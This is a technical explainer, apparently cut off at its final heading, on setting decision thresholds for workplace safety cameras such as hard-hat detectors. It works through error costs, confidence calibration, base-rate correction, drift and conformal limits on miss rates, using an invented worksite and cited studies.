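
Sequential testing means collecting observations one at a time and stopping when the evidence crosses an upper or lower bound. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s. It suits cameras because each new frame costs almost nothing.

Suppose each frame correctly shows whether a worker is wearing a hat three times in four. A frame that seems to show a bare head then triples the odds of a violation, and one that seems to show a hat divides them by three. The system starts at $p = 0.10$, or odds of 1 to 9, and stops at the perfect reviewer's thresholds, 0.033 and 0.70. Three bare-looking frames in a row raise the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, and the system flags. Two hat-looking frames lower them to 1 to 81, a probability of 0.012, and it passes. A bare-looking frame and a hat-looking frame cancel out, so the system keeps watching, or defers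 when its time runs out.

Deferring immediately has a cost of 3. If the system waits for two frames first, it can pass about half of these cases without a review, which lowers the average cost to about 2. Hellman and Raviv prove more generally that the share of undecided cases falls exponentially as observations accumulate.

The proof requires observations to be independent, given the truth, and frames from one camera often aren't. If the sun is in the lens, three bare-looking frames may all come from the same error. The system then calculates 0.75 when the evidence supports only the 0.25 that one frame would give, and it flags a case it should have deferred. Waiting until the worker has turned or moved out of the glare gives better evidence than collecting thirty frames in one second.

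Waiting also leaves people in danger for longer. In the example, using two frames lowers the expected cost by about 1 unit. At $p = 0.10$ the delay matters in one case out of ten, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than about 10 units to the cost of a real violation, roughly a ninth of the cost of missing it entirely. A one-second delay in flagging a missing hard hat in a quiet bay is well within that limit. But a forklift reversing at 2 metres a second towards someone 5 metres away arrives in 2.5 seconds. If two frames take one second, the person has only 1.5 seconds to hear the alarm and move. In cases like this, the system should sound the alarm on the first frame and use later frames only to decide what goes on record.

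### Whose costs count

The figures 90, 10 and 200 are judgements, and they hide who pays. The invented site can split the costs of a miss, a wrong file entry and a review between the people who bear them:

| Who bears the cost | Miss | False alarm on file | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Worker at risk | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker accused | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| Everyone together | 90 | 200 | 3 |

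With a perfect reviewer, an employer that counted everyone's costs would pass below 0.033 and flag above 0.985. One that counted only its own would pass below 0.10 and flag above 0.40, so it would overlook more danger and accuse more people without a review. At $p = 0.50$, flagging without a review saves the employer half a unit, while the accused worker's expected loss is 97.5 units.

Looking only at that row, the worker at risk would want the system to flag everything, and the worker accused would want it to flag nothing. In hard hat detection they are usually the same person, which reduces the conflict. In drowsiness detection the people at risk include everyone else on the road, and in misconduct detection they may be colleagues or the public.

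Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about who should weigh these costs (Karaca, 2021, *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*). Richard Rudner held that scientists who accept a hypothesis must judge how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that they should supply only probabilities and leave the decision to others, because the same evidence might be enough for a vet to give a polio vaccine to a monkey but not for a doctor to give it to a child. On Jeffrey's view, a camera vendor should report $p$ and the site should assign the costs.

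Karaca objects that developers also weigh errors earlier, during training. A developer who penalises misses more heavily than false alarms gets a different model from the same data. Karaca concludes that developers have to make social value judgements, guided by how much risk the model's intended users can accept. The objection is sound, and it gives employers a reason to ask vendors which errors they penalised more heavily. But the intended user of a workplace camera is the employer, not the accused worker. Jeffrey's position, as Karaca describes it, suits a workplace better because it leaves this weighing to people who use the results or are affected by them.

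Adding everyone's costs together is a choice. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which discusses decisions about criminal defendants, treats how to weigh their claims against other people's as a substantive question, and adds that decision-makers may be averse to risk or give some people's interests priority. Someone who thinks that no one should carry a false accusation for the sake of small savings to others would always require a review for file entries, without calculating costs. The threshold of 0.985 already comes close to that rule.

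A group can also set the figures together. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) tried one way to do this in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. Participants list the harms of acting when they shouldn't and of not acting when they should, discuss them, and each divide 100 points among them. The share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly is the threshold. A safety committee that gave 10 points to false alarms and 90 to misses would arrive at the site's threshold of 0.10.

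Ninety-five postgraduates with healthcare experience took part in seven groups, and the results varied. Two groups considering the same change of HIV treatment set thresholds of 24% and 46%. One group weighing tuberculosis treatment moved from 61% to 52% when it repeated the exercise. The pilot shows that people can complete the exercise, but because no patients took part, it doesn't show that the people who would bear the harm would accept the result.

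Calculated and instinctive thresholds can differ far more than that. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculated thresholds for treating one form of tuberculosis are around 2–3%, while most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. In a study of 28 participants in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that participants chose by instinct. Doctors seem to feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. Supervisors may well feel the same about confronting an innocent worker, so a site should ask whether a high threshold reflects the worker's interests or the supervisor's discomfort.

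### How far the thresholds move

Nobody can justify the exact cost figures, so the site should check how changing them affects the result. The table uses the imperfect reviewer and changes one cost at a time.

| Costs | Flag above, if there is no reviewer | Defer between |
|---|---|---|
| Miss 90, false alarm 10, review 3 | 0.10 | 0.043 and 0.35 |
| Miss 45 | 0.18 | 0.085 and 0.46 |
| Miss 180 | 0.05 | 0.022 and 0.24 |
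| False alarm 5 | 0.05 | 0.040 and 0.13 |
| False alarm 20 | 0.18 | 0.049 and 0.57 |
| Review 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.025 and 0.43 |
| Review 6 | 0.10 | 0.080 and 0.19 |
| False alarm 200 (personal file) | 0.69 | 0.143 and 0.94 |

Among the warnings, the lower threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.09, while the upper one ranges from 0.13 to 0.57. The cost of a false alarm barely affects the lower threshold but largely determines the upper one, above which the system reports violations without asking anyone. Employers therefore need the accused workers' view most when they set the upper threshold. Small changes to the lower threshold still affect the reviewer's workload, because most checks are harmless and have a low $p$.

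The cost of a miss also differs by location, so one pair of thresholds for a whole site is probably wrong. Missing a bare head under a crane might cost 180 and missing one in a covered walkway 45, which would put the upper threshold at 0.24 under the crane and 0.46 in the walkway. Medical thresholds vary even more. De Rooij and colleagues cite a study of patients with HIV in which the threshold for treating suspected tuberculosis was 3.4% for unstable hospital patients and 79.6% for stable ones.

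If people can't agree on costs, the site can limit how many cases it defers. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with the optimal rule for this version of the problem too, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that sets separate limits on abstentions for real violations and harmless cases. A limit still implies a judgement about costs. If a site reviews only 50 cases a shift when 200 would be worth reviewing at a cost of 3 each, it is acting as if each review cost much more than 3.

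## Check whether the confidence scores can be trusted

The cost thresholds apply to probabilities, but a detector's confidence score may not be a probability. Ordinary training teaches a model to tell hats from bare heads, but it doesn't ensure that detections scored 0.83 are correct 83% of the time. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of a widely used family of object detectors, warns that these detectors' confidence values aren't necessarily calibrated. A site has to compare the scores with what people find when they check the cases.

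### Measuring calibration

Let $S$ be the score of a case, and let $V$ be 1 if the case is a real violation and 0 if it isn't. The scores are calibrated if, for every value $s$,

$$P(V = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

Few cases share exactly the same score, so the usual way to check calibration is to sort cases into bins of similar score and compare each bin's mean score with its share of real violations. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this method. A reliability diagram plots each bin's share of real violations against its mean score. Calibrated scores give points on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

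Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between share and score, weighted by the number of cases $n_m$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share real}_m - \text{mean score}_m\,\bigr|$$

As an invented example, suppose a safety officer at a second site checks 1,000 flags.

| Flags | Mean score | Real violations | Share real | Gap | Weighted gap |
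|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.95 | 280 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 300 | 0.55 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The ECE is 0.16. The gap between confidence and accuracy is widest among the highest scores, where it matters most. An employer that recorded every flag from the top bin in workers' personal files would expect about 20 false entries and get 120. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.25.

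A low ECE can hide differences between cameras. If one camera's flags are right 90% of the time and another's 50%, an equal mix of the two with a mean score of 0.70 looks perfectly calibrated. Small bins can also mislead because their results are noisy. If the true share of correct flags is 70%, the observed share in a bin of 25 can easily be anywhere from about 52% to 88%.

ECE also ignores whatever the model fails to detect, because a missed object has no confidence score. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors trained on clear daytime driving scenes, without retraining, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The ECE of the three YOLO models never rose above 0.022 and was lower at night than by day, yet their overall detection accuracy fell by more than half at night. One of them, YOLO11m, found 55% of the people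 by day and 36% at night, while the share of its person detections that were correct only fell from 75% to 74%. On a worksite, the same pattern would mean that flags stayed about as reliable as before while misses rose sharply.

Calibration also depends on the type of detector. DETR, which uses a different design, had an ECE of 0.44 by day and 0.58 at night in the same tests.

### Repairing the scores

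The simplest repair is temperature scaling. A model computes its score from an internal number called a logit, which for a yes-or-no question is the logarithm of the odds, $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ and converts the result back into a score:

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of cases that a person has labelled and the model didn't train on. A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. At the second site, $T = 3.5$ turns 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 into 0.70, 0.58 and 0.51. The observed shares were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, so the ECE falls from 0.16 to about 0.01. A fair test would need new flags, because the officer chose $T$ to fit these.

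Real results can be almost as good. On a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way. They also explain that networks become overconfident because, even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training keeps raising its confidence to reduce the measured error further.

Two other common repairs are Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, and isotonic regression, which fits a stepped curve that never goes down as the score rises.

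Any of these methods can fail if the labelled cases come from somewhere other than the site where the system is used. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, tested a detector on a collection of everyday photographs and found a calibration error of 12.8 percentage points. Isotonic regression cut the error to 1.3 when it was fitted on matching photographs, but raised it to 14.2 when it was fitted on a different collection. A vendor's calibration from other customers' sites could therefore make the scores at a new site less reliable than the raw ones.

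There is good reason to calibrate each camera separately. Even within one image, detectors are generally less well calibrated at the edges than in the middle, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Size may matter too. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested whether detectors could give the probability that a region of a street scene is empty, and found that a correction fitted for regions of one size failed at others. A gate camera that sees workers close up and a yard camera that sees them from far away probably need different corrections.

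Per-camera calibration needs labels, and a busy site can collect them fairly quickly. If ten cameras share the invented site's checks equally, each produces about 24 flags a shift, of which 4 or 5 are real. If reviewers label every flag for 20 shifts, each camera will have nearly 500 labelled flags, about 90 of them real, which is probably enough for Platt scaling. These labels don't cover scores below the flagging threshold of 0.60, so someone also has to label a sample of passed checks.

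*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* raises a further problem with detecting missing equipment. Object detectors score the objects they find but give no probability that a place is empty. If a system reports a bare head because it found a person and no helmet, its scores of 0.91 for the person and 0.42 for a possible helmet don't give the probability of a violation. The site has to calibrate the final verdict or use a detector that learned "bare head" as its own category.

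*Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* describes a pipeline that sends a detector's scores to a vision-language model and instructs it to treat 0.70 or more as strong evidence that the detection is real. The paper calls score bands like this one "calibration", but it reports no test of how often detections scored 0.70 are correct.

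### What a score means when violations are rare

A detector can be perfectly calibrated in a vendor's test but badly overconfident on site because violations are rarer there. Test sets often contain many violations because developers need examples to learn from. For example, half the cases in a calibration set might be violations, compared with 0.5% at a hypothetical site.

Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If $b_{\text{cal}}$ is the base rate in the calibration set and $b_{\text{site}}$ the base rate on site, the corrected probability $p$ for a score $s$ follows from

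$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{b_{\text{site}}/(1-b_{\text{site}})}{b_{\text{cal}}/(1-b_{\text{cal}})}$$

A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. In the calibration set, the odds before seeing the image were even, so the whole factor of 19 came from the image. On site, the odds before seeing the image are 1 to 199, so the corrected odds are 19 to 199, and $p$ is about 0.087. More than nine in ten cases with this score would be harmless.

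Correcting the scores changes what the system should do. With the imperfect reviewer, the site defers cases with corrected probabilities between 0.043 and 0.35, which correspond to vendor scores of about 0.90 to 0.991, and flags anything higher. The 10:42 case has a vendor score of 0.83 but a corrected probability of only 0.024, so the system should pass it. If 0.83 had been the true probability, a warning would have been right.

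Platt scaling can make this correction, but temperature scaling can't. A score of 0.5 on this site should become 0.005, but its logit is zero, and dividing zero by any $T$ leaves it at zero. Platt scaling also adds a constant, which can subtract 5.3, the logarithm of 199, from every logit. In one test in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.99 to 0.54, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.002.

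The formula's weakness is that it assumes the site and the test differ only in their mix of violations and harmless cases. Violations and harmless cases on site must each look the way they did in the test. If the site has a kind of hood that the vendor never photographed, the evidence is weaker than the score implies.

The site also has to know its base rate of violations, which is hard to measure when violations are rare. If someone labels 1,000 random checks and finds 5 violations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 1.2%. The chance that a detection scored 0.95 is a real violation is then between 3% and 18%, a range that includes the 10% flagging threshold. The base rate can also change. If a rack of helmets at the entrance halves the number of violations, that chance falls from 8.7% to about 4.5%, even though the camera and the model haven't changed.

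### Calibration and ranking are different things

A detector that gave every one of the 10,000 checks a score of 0.005 would be perfectly calibrated on the invented site but useless for telling violations from harmless checks. If another detector gave every real violation 0.30 and every harmless check 0.20, its scores would be wrong as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.25 would separate the two groups perfectly.

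AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Ranking limits how well any threshold can separate violations from harmless cases, but a threshold chosen by weighing false alarms against missed violations works as intended only if the scores are also calibrated.

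Temperature scaling does not change how a model ranks yes-or-no cases. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports that, on cervical screening images, it cut expected calibration error by 85–95% but did not improve the model's ability to tell cases apart.

Thresholds must be recomputed whenever the scores are rescaled, because rescaling changes which detections pass them. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), a study of drone detection, temperature scaling slightly worsened the expected calibration error of an already well-calibrated detector, from 0.051 to 0.058. Because the thresholds were unchanged, the number of detections above a very low one also fell from 102,801 to 41,000.

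### Confident errors that recalibration can't repair

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026), a study of false warnings near excavators, shows what happens when the ranking is poor. Zhou took construction photographs that contained workers and an excavator, erased the workers with editing software, and pasted one of them back in to make two versions, one with the worker close to the machine and one with the same worker well clear of it. Manual screening left 355 pairs. Zhou then asked two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, whether the worker was close enough to be struck.

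Qwen called 74% of the safe scenes hazardous, and InternVL called all of them hazardous. Distance made little difference, as Qwen reported a hazard in 66% of scenes even in the quarter where the worker stood farthest away.

The models' internal activations encoded the distance. Zhou trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, and it separated near from far in new scenes with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, compared with only 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own answers. The presence of both objects drove those answers. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's hazard rate fell to 11%. Adding a worker anywhere in the picture raised the hazard score more than moving the worker into the danger zone did, by a factor of 2.4 in Qwen and 3.2 in InternVL.

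Moving the threshold helped little. With the threshold set to catch 78% of the hazardous scenes, Qwen clears 36% of the safe ones (its specificity). Zhou also tried adjusting Qwen's internal state whenever the encoded distance indicated that the worker was far away, which raised specificity to 58% at the same 78% detection rate. The encoded distance contained information that the final score had lost, so no threshold on that score could recover it.

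These adjustments aren't a ready-made fix, since none of them changed any of InternVL's answers. The distance signal also failed to carry over to 140 unedited site photographs, where its AUROC was 0.52 (0.5 is chance). On those photographs, Qwen caught 93% of the violations but correctly cleared only 11% of the safe scenes. If one scene in twenty were a real violation, about 5% of Qwen's flags would be correct, roughly what a site would get by flagging scenes at random.

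Recalibration could make Qwen's scores on those photographs accurate without making them useful. Half of the 140 photographs showed violations, and the scores barely separated the two halves (AUROC 0.56), so a correct recalibration would push nearly every score towards 0.5. The ECE would be close to zero, but the site would flag nearly every case. If the scores were then corrected for a base rate of 0.5%, they would fall to about 0.005, and the site would pass nearly every case. A site with this problem needs different evidence. Zhou suggests a separate module that measures distance and controls the model's answer, or further training on scenes where worker and machine appear together safely. For a reversing forklift, measuring the distance directly seems safer.

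### Confidence in vision-language models

Software can get a confidence score from a vision-language model in three common ways. It can read the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, prompt the model for a confidence rating, or repeat the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

Step-by-step reasoning tends to make the probability a model assigns to its answer a less reliable measure of confidence. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested several open models on four sets of picture questions in *The Cost of Reasoning*, which the construction pipeline's paper cites for its finding of systematic overconfidence. With reasoning, InternVL3-9B's ECE on mathematical picture questions rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Welch and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning text, which usually reaches a conclusion before the model gives its answer, so the model assigns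 that answer a high probability whether or not it is correct.

The researchers tested the explanation by masking every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputing the probability. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, the score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210.

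Agreement between repeated answers held up better. Welch and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the majority as the score. Reasoning improved the calibration of this score in all sixteen combinations of model and question set, but agreement wasn't always the best option. For InternVL3-9B on the mathematical questions, agreement after reasoning had an ECE of 0.125, which is better than 0.200 but much worse than the 0.047 the model achieved by answering directly. Checking for a hard hat is a simple visual judgement, so a site should try the direct answer first and sample ten answers only if reasoning makes the verdicts more accurate.

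Checking whether repeated samples agree won't catch an error that the model makes every time. In Zhou's safe scenes, InternVL's average preference for "hazard" corresponds to a probability above 0.999, so ten samples would almost always agree on the wrong answer.

Stated confidence looks the weakest of the three. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rate their own certainty from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues measured a model's confidence just before and just after phrases such as "let me recheck" in its reasoning. For one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, confidence moved by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of these cases, and there was no general drop. When they hid the whole reasoning text from the model, its confidence went up.

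Training a model to be better calibrated didn't fix this. Yang and colleagues replaced a model's description of the picture with a different one and checked whether its confidence changed. Confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases for the original model, and in 82–90% of cases for a version trained with a method called VL-Calibration. A model can get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, even if its confidence doesn't depend on what is in the picture. In *VL-Calibration* (2026), most of the confident wrong answers analyzed came from hallucinated visual details.

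All these tests used fairly small open models, and most of the questions were about mathematics or general knowledge. Larger models may do better. A site can check its own system at little cost by having people label a few hundred of its clips and drawing a reliability diagram for the score its vendor uses.

### How drift shows up

Calibration gets worse as the site changes. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar settings, reports that scores can become too high or too low, and that the error can vary with an object's type, size and position in the image. *Ev-YOLO* (2026) notes that corrections fitted under the original conditions are known to work poorly under new ones. Sites need to catch worsening calibration before it affects many people.

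Errors caused by fading light tend to follow a daily or seasonal pattern. The construction pipeline produced intermittent false alarms for protective equipment when the lighting varied. Night tests by Mahin and colleagues suggest that cameras also detect fewer people in the dark. A supervisor could mistake the resulting drop in flags for better behaviour. Comparing the number of people each camera detects with the number who signed in at the gate would reveal the missed detections.

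When an employer issues new uniforms or helmets, the number of flags jumps that day. The flags cluster on the people wearing the new kit, often with high scores, so calibration errors appear first in the top bin of the reliability diagram. If wind or a maintenance crew turns a camera, the jump affects everyone that camera sees, and people change size and position in its images. Separate charts for each camera show both problems sooner than a site-wide average.

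A fall in the base rate can look like drift. If the helmet rack works, there are fewer flags and a smaller share of them are real, but the scores of harmless checks do not change. If there is drift because the lighting or uniforms have changed, those scores move. The site should respond to a lower base rate by putting the new rate into the odds formula, and to drift by labelling new cases and refitting the correction.

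Labeling a weekly sample of flags can show whether the scores are still reliable. At the hypothetical site, about 18% of flags are real, so a sample of 50 should contain about nine real violations. If nothing has changed, the chance of finding two or fewer is less than half a percent. Finding so few justifies checking the cameras the same day. Until someone recalibrates the cameras, a reviewer should check their cases before anything goes on an employee's file.

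Recalibrating the confidence scores doesn't restore detail that the camera no longer captures. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier tests on foggy street scenes, where recalibration improved the scores but the detector still located objects less accurately. It adds that thresholds tuned once on the original data don't guarantee any particular miss rate after conditions change. If a camera captures too little detail at dusk, the remedy is a lamp or new training footage.

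## Set the thresholds and state what they guarantee

Cost-based thresholds work only if the detector's scores are reliable probabilities, and often they aren't. A site can still use a log of past violations and their scores to limit how many real violations its system misses. That limit has a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee is narrower than it first appears.

### The risk–coverage curve

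Raising the confidence threshold in selective prediction lowers coverage, the share of cases the model decides. It should also lower the selective risk, the error rate on the cases the model does decide. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this the risk–coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Plotting the selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

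In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to a network that sorted small pictures into ten categories with an error rate of about 6.5%. They ranked about 5,000 labelled pictures by the network's confidence and searched for the lowest threshold that would keep the true error rate under a target with 99.9% probability. On about 5,000 other pictures, coverage was 96% with a 5% target, 85% with a 2% target and 79% with a 1% target, and the actual error rate stayed under the target each time.

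If the network had ranked every correct answer ahead of every mistake, it could have decided 93.5% of the pictures without an error. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace the shortfall from this ideal to inherently unclear cases, weak models, poor ranking, small samples, and imperfect training or changed conditions. A site can't do much about unclear cases, but it can choose the signal used for ranking.

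### Which confidence signal to use

The simplest signal of uncertainty is the top score, the probability of the model's most likely answer. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the answers. For a yes-or-no question, all three rank cases identically because they depend only on how far the probability of "yes" is from 0.5.

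Margin and entropy can disagree about which detection is more doubtful when there are three possible answers, such as "helmet", "no helmet" and "head not visible". Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have the same top score as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The first case is more doubtful by margin (0 against 0.25), but the second is more doubtful by entropy (1.5 bits against 1). Margin seems more useful when the system has to choose between the two leading answers, and entropy when it has to detect that the probability is spread across all the answers.

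A fourth signal is agreement between several models. Rabanser and Papernot compared signals on pictures in 100 categories. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because it changes which cases rank highest. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged.

Agreement between models isn't always a better measure of confidence than the top score. *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (2026) tested a model that had to pick out the right object among similar ones, and measured how many of nine other saved versions of the model agreed with the final one. The error rate was 35.3% on the 18.4% of queries where all of them agreed, compared with 29.4% on the same number of queries chosen by top score. Saved versions of one model probably share more mistakes than independently trained networks do. Geifman and El-Yaniv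 also found the top score hard to beat. At 60% coverage on a large set of photographs, it gave a 10% error rate, compared with more than 20% for a method that randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the answer varies. A site should start with the top score and use several models only if they do better on its own footage.

### A limit on misses

The error rate on decided cases is a poor target when violations are rare. If the invented site's system marked every check as a pass, it would have 100% coverage and an error rate of only 0.5%, but it would miss every bare head.

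*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes this failure in a system that released lung cancer patients without review, flagged them or deferred them. About 23% of the patients had the medical event the system was meant to predict. A single threshold for all patients, with a 10% limit on overall errors, guarantees protection from wrongful release for only $1 - 0.10/0.228$, or 56%, of the patients who had the event. At the invented site's base rate of 0.5%, the same formula gives no guarantee. When Li and colleagues corrected the scores for a lower event rate, the shared threshold reduced reviews partly by releasing patients who had the event.

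The remedy is to set the lower threshold, below which the system passes a case, from real violations alone. The method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn past scores into guarantees without assuming anything about how the model works. The site collects $n$ past violations, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and chooses the highest miss rate it will accept, $\alpha$. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

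$$k = \lfloor \alpha\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. With 200 past violations and a limit of 10%, $\alpha(n+1)$ is 20.1, so the threshold is the 20th smallest score.

A new violation's score can fall into any of 201 positions among the 200 old scores, and if the new violation is like the old ones, each position is equally likely. Twenty of those positions are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 20/201, or just under 10%.

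The limit holds even if the scores aren't calibrated and the site doesn't know its base rate. It also holds if the helmet rack halves the number of violations, provided the remaining violations look like the old ones. A weak detector can meet the limit too, but only with a threshold so low that it flags or defers many harmless cases.

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested the method on two public detectors and 4,306 images. A fixed threshold of 0.5 missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images with one detector and 8.4% with the other. Sandireddy randomly split the images in half 200 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. With misses limited to 5%, the detectors missed 4.8% and 4.9% on average, and raised false alarms on 2.3% and 1.4% of the harmless images.

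Stricter limits cause many more false alarms. At a 1% limit, the false alarm rates rose to 9.2% and 6.9% because the detectors gave some real fires scores close to zero. If the invented site's hard-hat detector behaved like the first detector, tightening the limit from 5% to 1% would raise its false alarms from about 230 to 915 a shift.

### Rare dangers are the hardest to certify

If $k$ rounds down to zero, the site has no threshold to use and can't let the system pass anything. A 10% limit needs at least 9 recorded violations, a 5% limit 19, and a 1% limit 99. If someone steps behind a reversing forklift once a fortnight, recording 99 cases would take nearly four years, and longer if the site prevents most of these incidents, as it hopes to.

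The same problem arises in medicine, where *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on rare diseases, estimates that certifying 80% accuracy on just the most confident tenth of cases would take about 26,600 patients with the rarest conditions. For a rare and severe danger, a site should therefore sound the alarm on weak evidence or separate people from machines with a barrier, and it shouldn't advertise a miss rate.

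Even with enough records, the limit holds only on average over all the samples the site might have collected. The 200 violations it has may be unusually easy to detect, which would make the threshold too high. With $k = 20$, the true miss rate will usually be between 6% and 14%, and the chance that it exceeds 10% is about 47%.

A site can lower the threshold to be more confident that the miss rate stays within its limit. Setting the threshold at the 13th smallest score cuts the chance of a miss rate above 10% to about 3%, but causes more false alarms or reviews. A 1% limit that holds with 95% probability needs 299 recorded violations instead of 99.

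The limit also covers only the violations that the system clears without review. If the site sends everything above the threshold to the reviewer who misses one violation in ten, total misses could reach $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.10$, or 19% of violations.

### Conformal risk control

Counting misses treats them all as equally bad. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to any loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. If the largest possible loss is 1, the site picks the highest threshold at which the losses on the $n$ past violations total at most $\alpha(n+1) - 1$. The expected loss on the next violation is then at most $\alpha$.

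With 200 violations and a 10% limit, the total weight of past misses may reach 19.1. If every miss counts as 1, that allows 19 past misses, which gives the same threshold as before. If a miss under the crane counts as 1 and a miss in the covered walkway counts as a quarter, the site could accept 10 past misses under the crane and 36 in the walkway.

The method doesn't work for the error rate on decided cases, because that rate can rise when the system becomes more cautious. If one of a system's ten flags is wrong and a higher threshold removes a correct flag, the error rate rises from 10% to about 11%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if removing one past case barely changes the chosen threshold. In a test with 1,000 labelled photographs and a target of 90% accuracy, the necessary correction was 0.6 percentage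 points. Without it, accuracy was just below 90%.

All these guarantees are averages over cases. If 80% of violations happen at a gate camera that misses 5% of them, and 20% at a yard camera that misses 30%, the site meets its 10% limit exactly, but someone who works only in the yard gets much less protection than the limit suggests. Sandireddy's detectors show the same effect. They caught nearly every image with both fire and smoke but only about 92% of those with smoke alone, against a target of 95%. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the detectors fell short on the images that matter most for an early warning.

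The invented site therefore limits its promise to workers: "We expect the system to miss about one in ten hard-hat violations like the 200 we recorded in March. Some cameras will miss more."

### When new violations aren't like old ones

The counting argument assumes that old and new violations are exchangeable, meaning any order is equally likely. This assumption fails at worksites in at least three ways.

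Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) shows that in the extreme case, where each independent event contributes several identical scores, the sample behaves as if it had only one score per event. If the site's 200 violations are really 20 incidents with ten frames each, the average miss rate stays near 10%, but the plausible range widens from 6–14% to 1–25%. A stricter 1% limit fails. With 100 frames from ten incidents, the formula appears to certify that limit, but the threshold is the lowest of only ten independent scores, so the expected miss rate is 1/11, or 9%. The site should keep one frame per incident, chosen the way the live system would see it.

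Near-duplicate images can also make test results look better than they should. Sandireddy found two nearly identical images among the misses, and random splitting can put one image from such a pair on each side of the split.

The miss rate can also rise when a site changes. If 15% of new violations involve a hood that the detector always scores near zero, and the other 85% look like the old ones, the miss rate rises from 10% to $0.85 \times 0.10 + 0.15$, or 23.5%. The old scores would not show this increase.

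The third problem is that recorded violations are mostly the ones somebody noticed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical version back to 1983, when Begg and Greenes described how estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong if doctors confirm the disease only in patients they chose to examine further. A camera system can create the same bias in its own data. The invented site's detector flags 90% of violations at a threshold of 0.60. If the site's log contains only confirmed flags, every score in it is at least 0.60. A new threshold set on that log to miss 10% of violations then discards a tenth of the ones the detector had been flagging, so the true miss rate is 19%. Repeating this with the new flags raises it to 27%, although the stated limit is still 10%.

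To avoid this, the site must find violations without the detector's help. At a base rate of 0.5%, finding 200 takes about 40,000 randomly chosen checks, or roughly 56 hours of labelling at five seconds each. The site can save time by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring checks and weighting each violation to compensate. Violations hidden from the camera will still be missing from the sample.

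### Methods that relax the assumption

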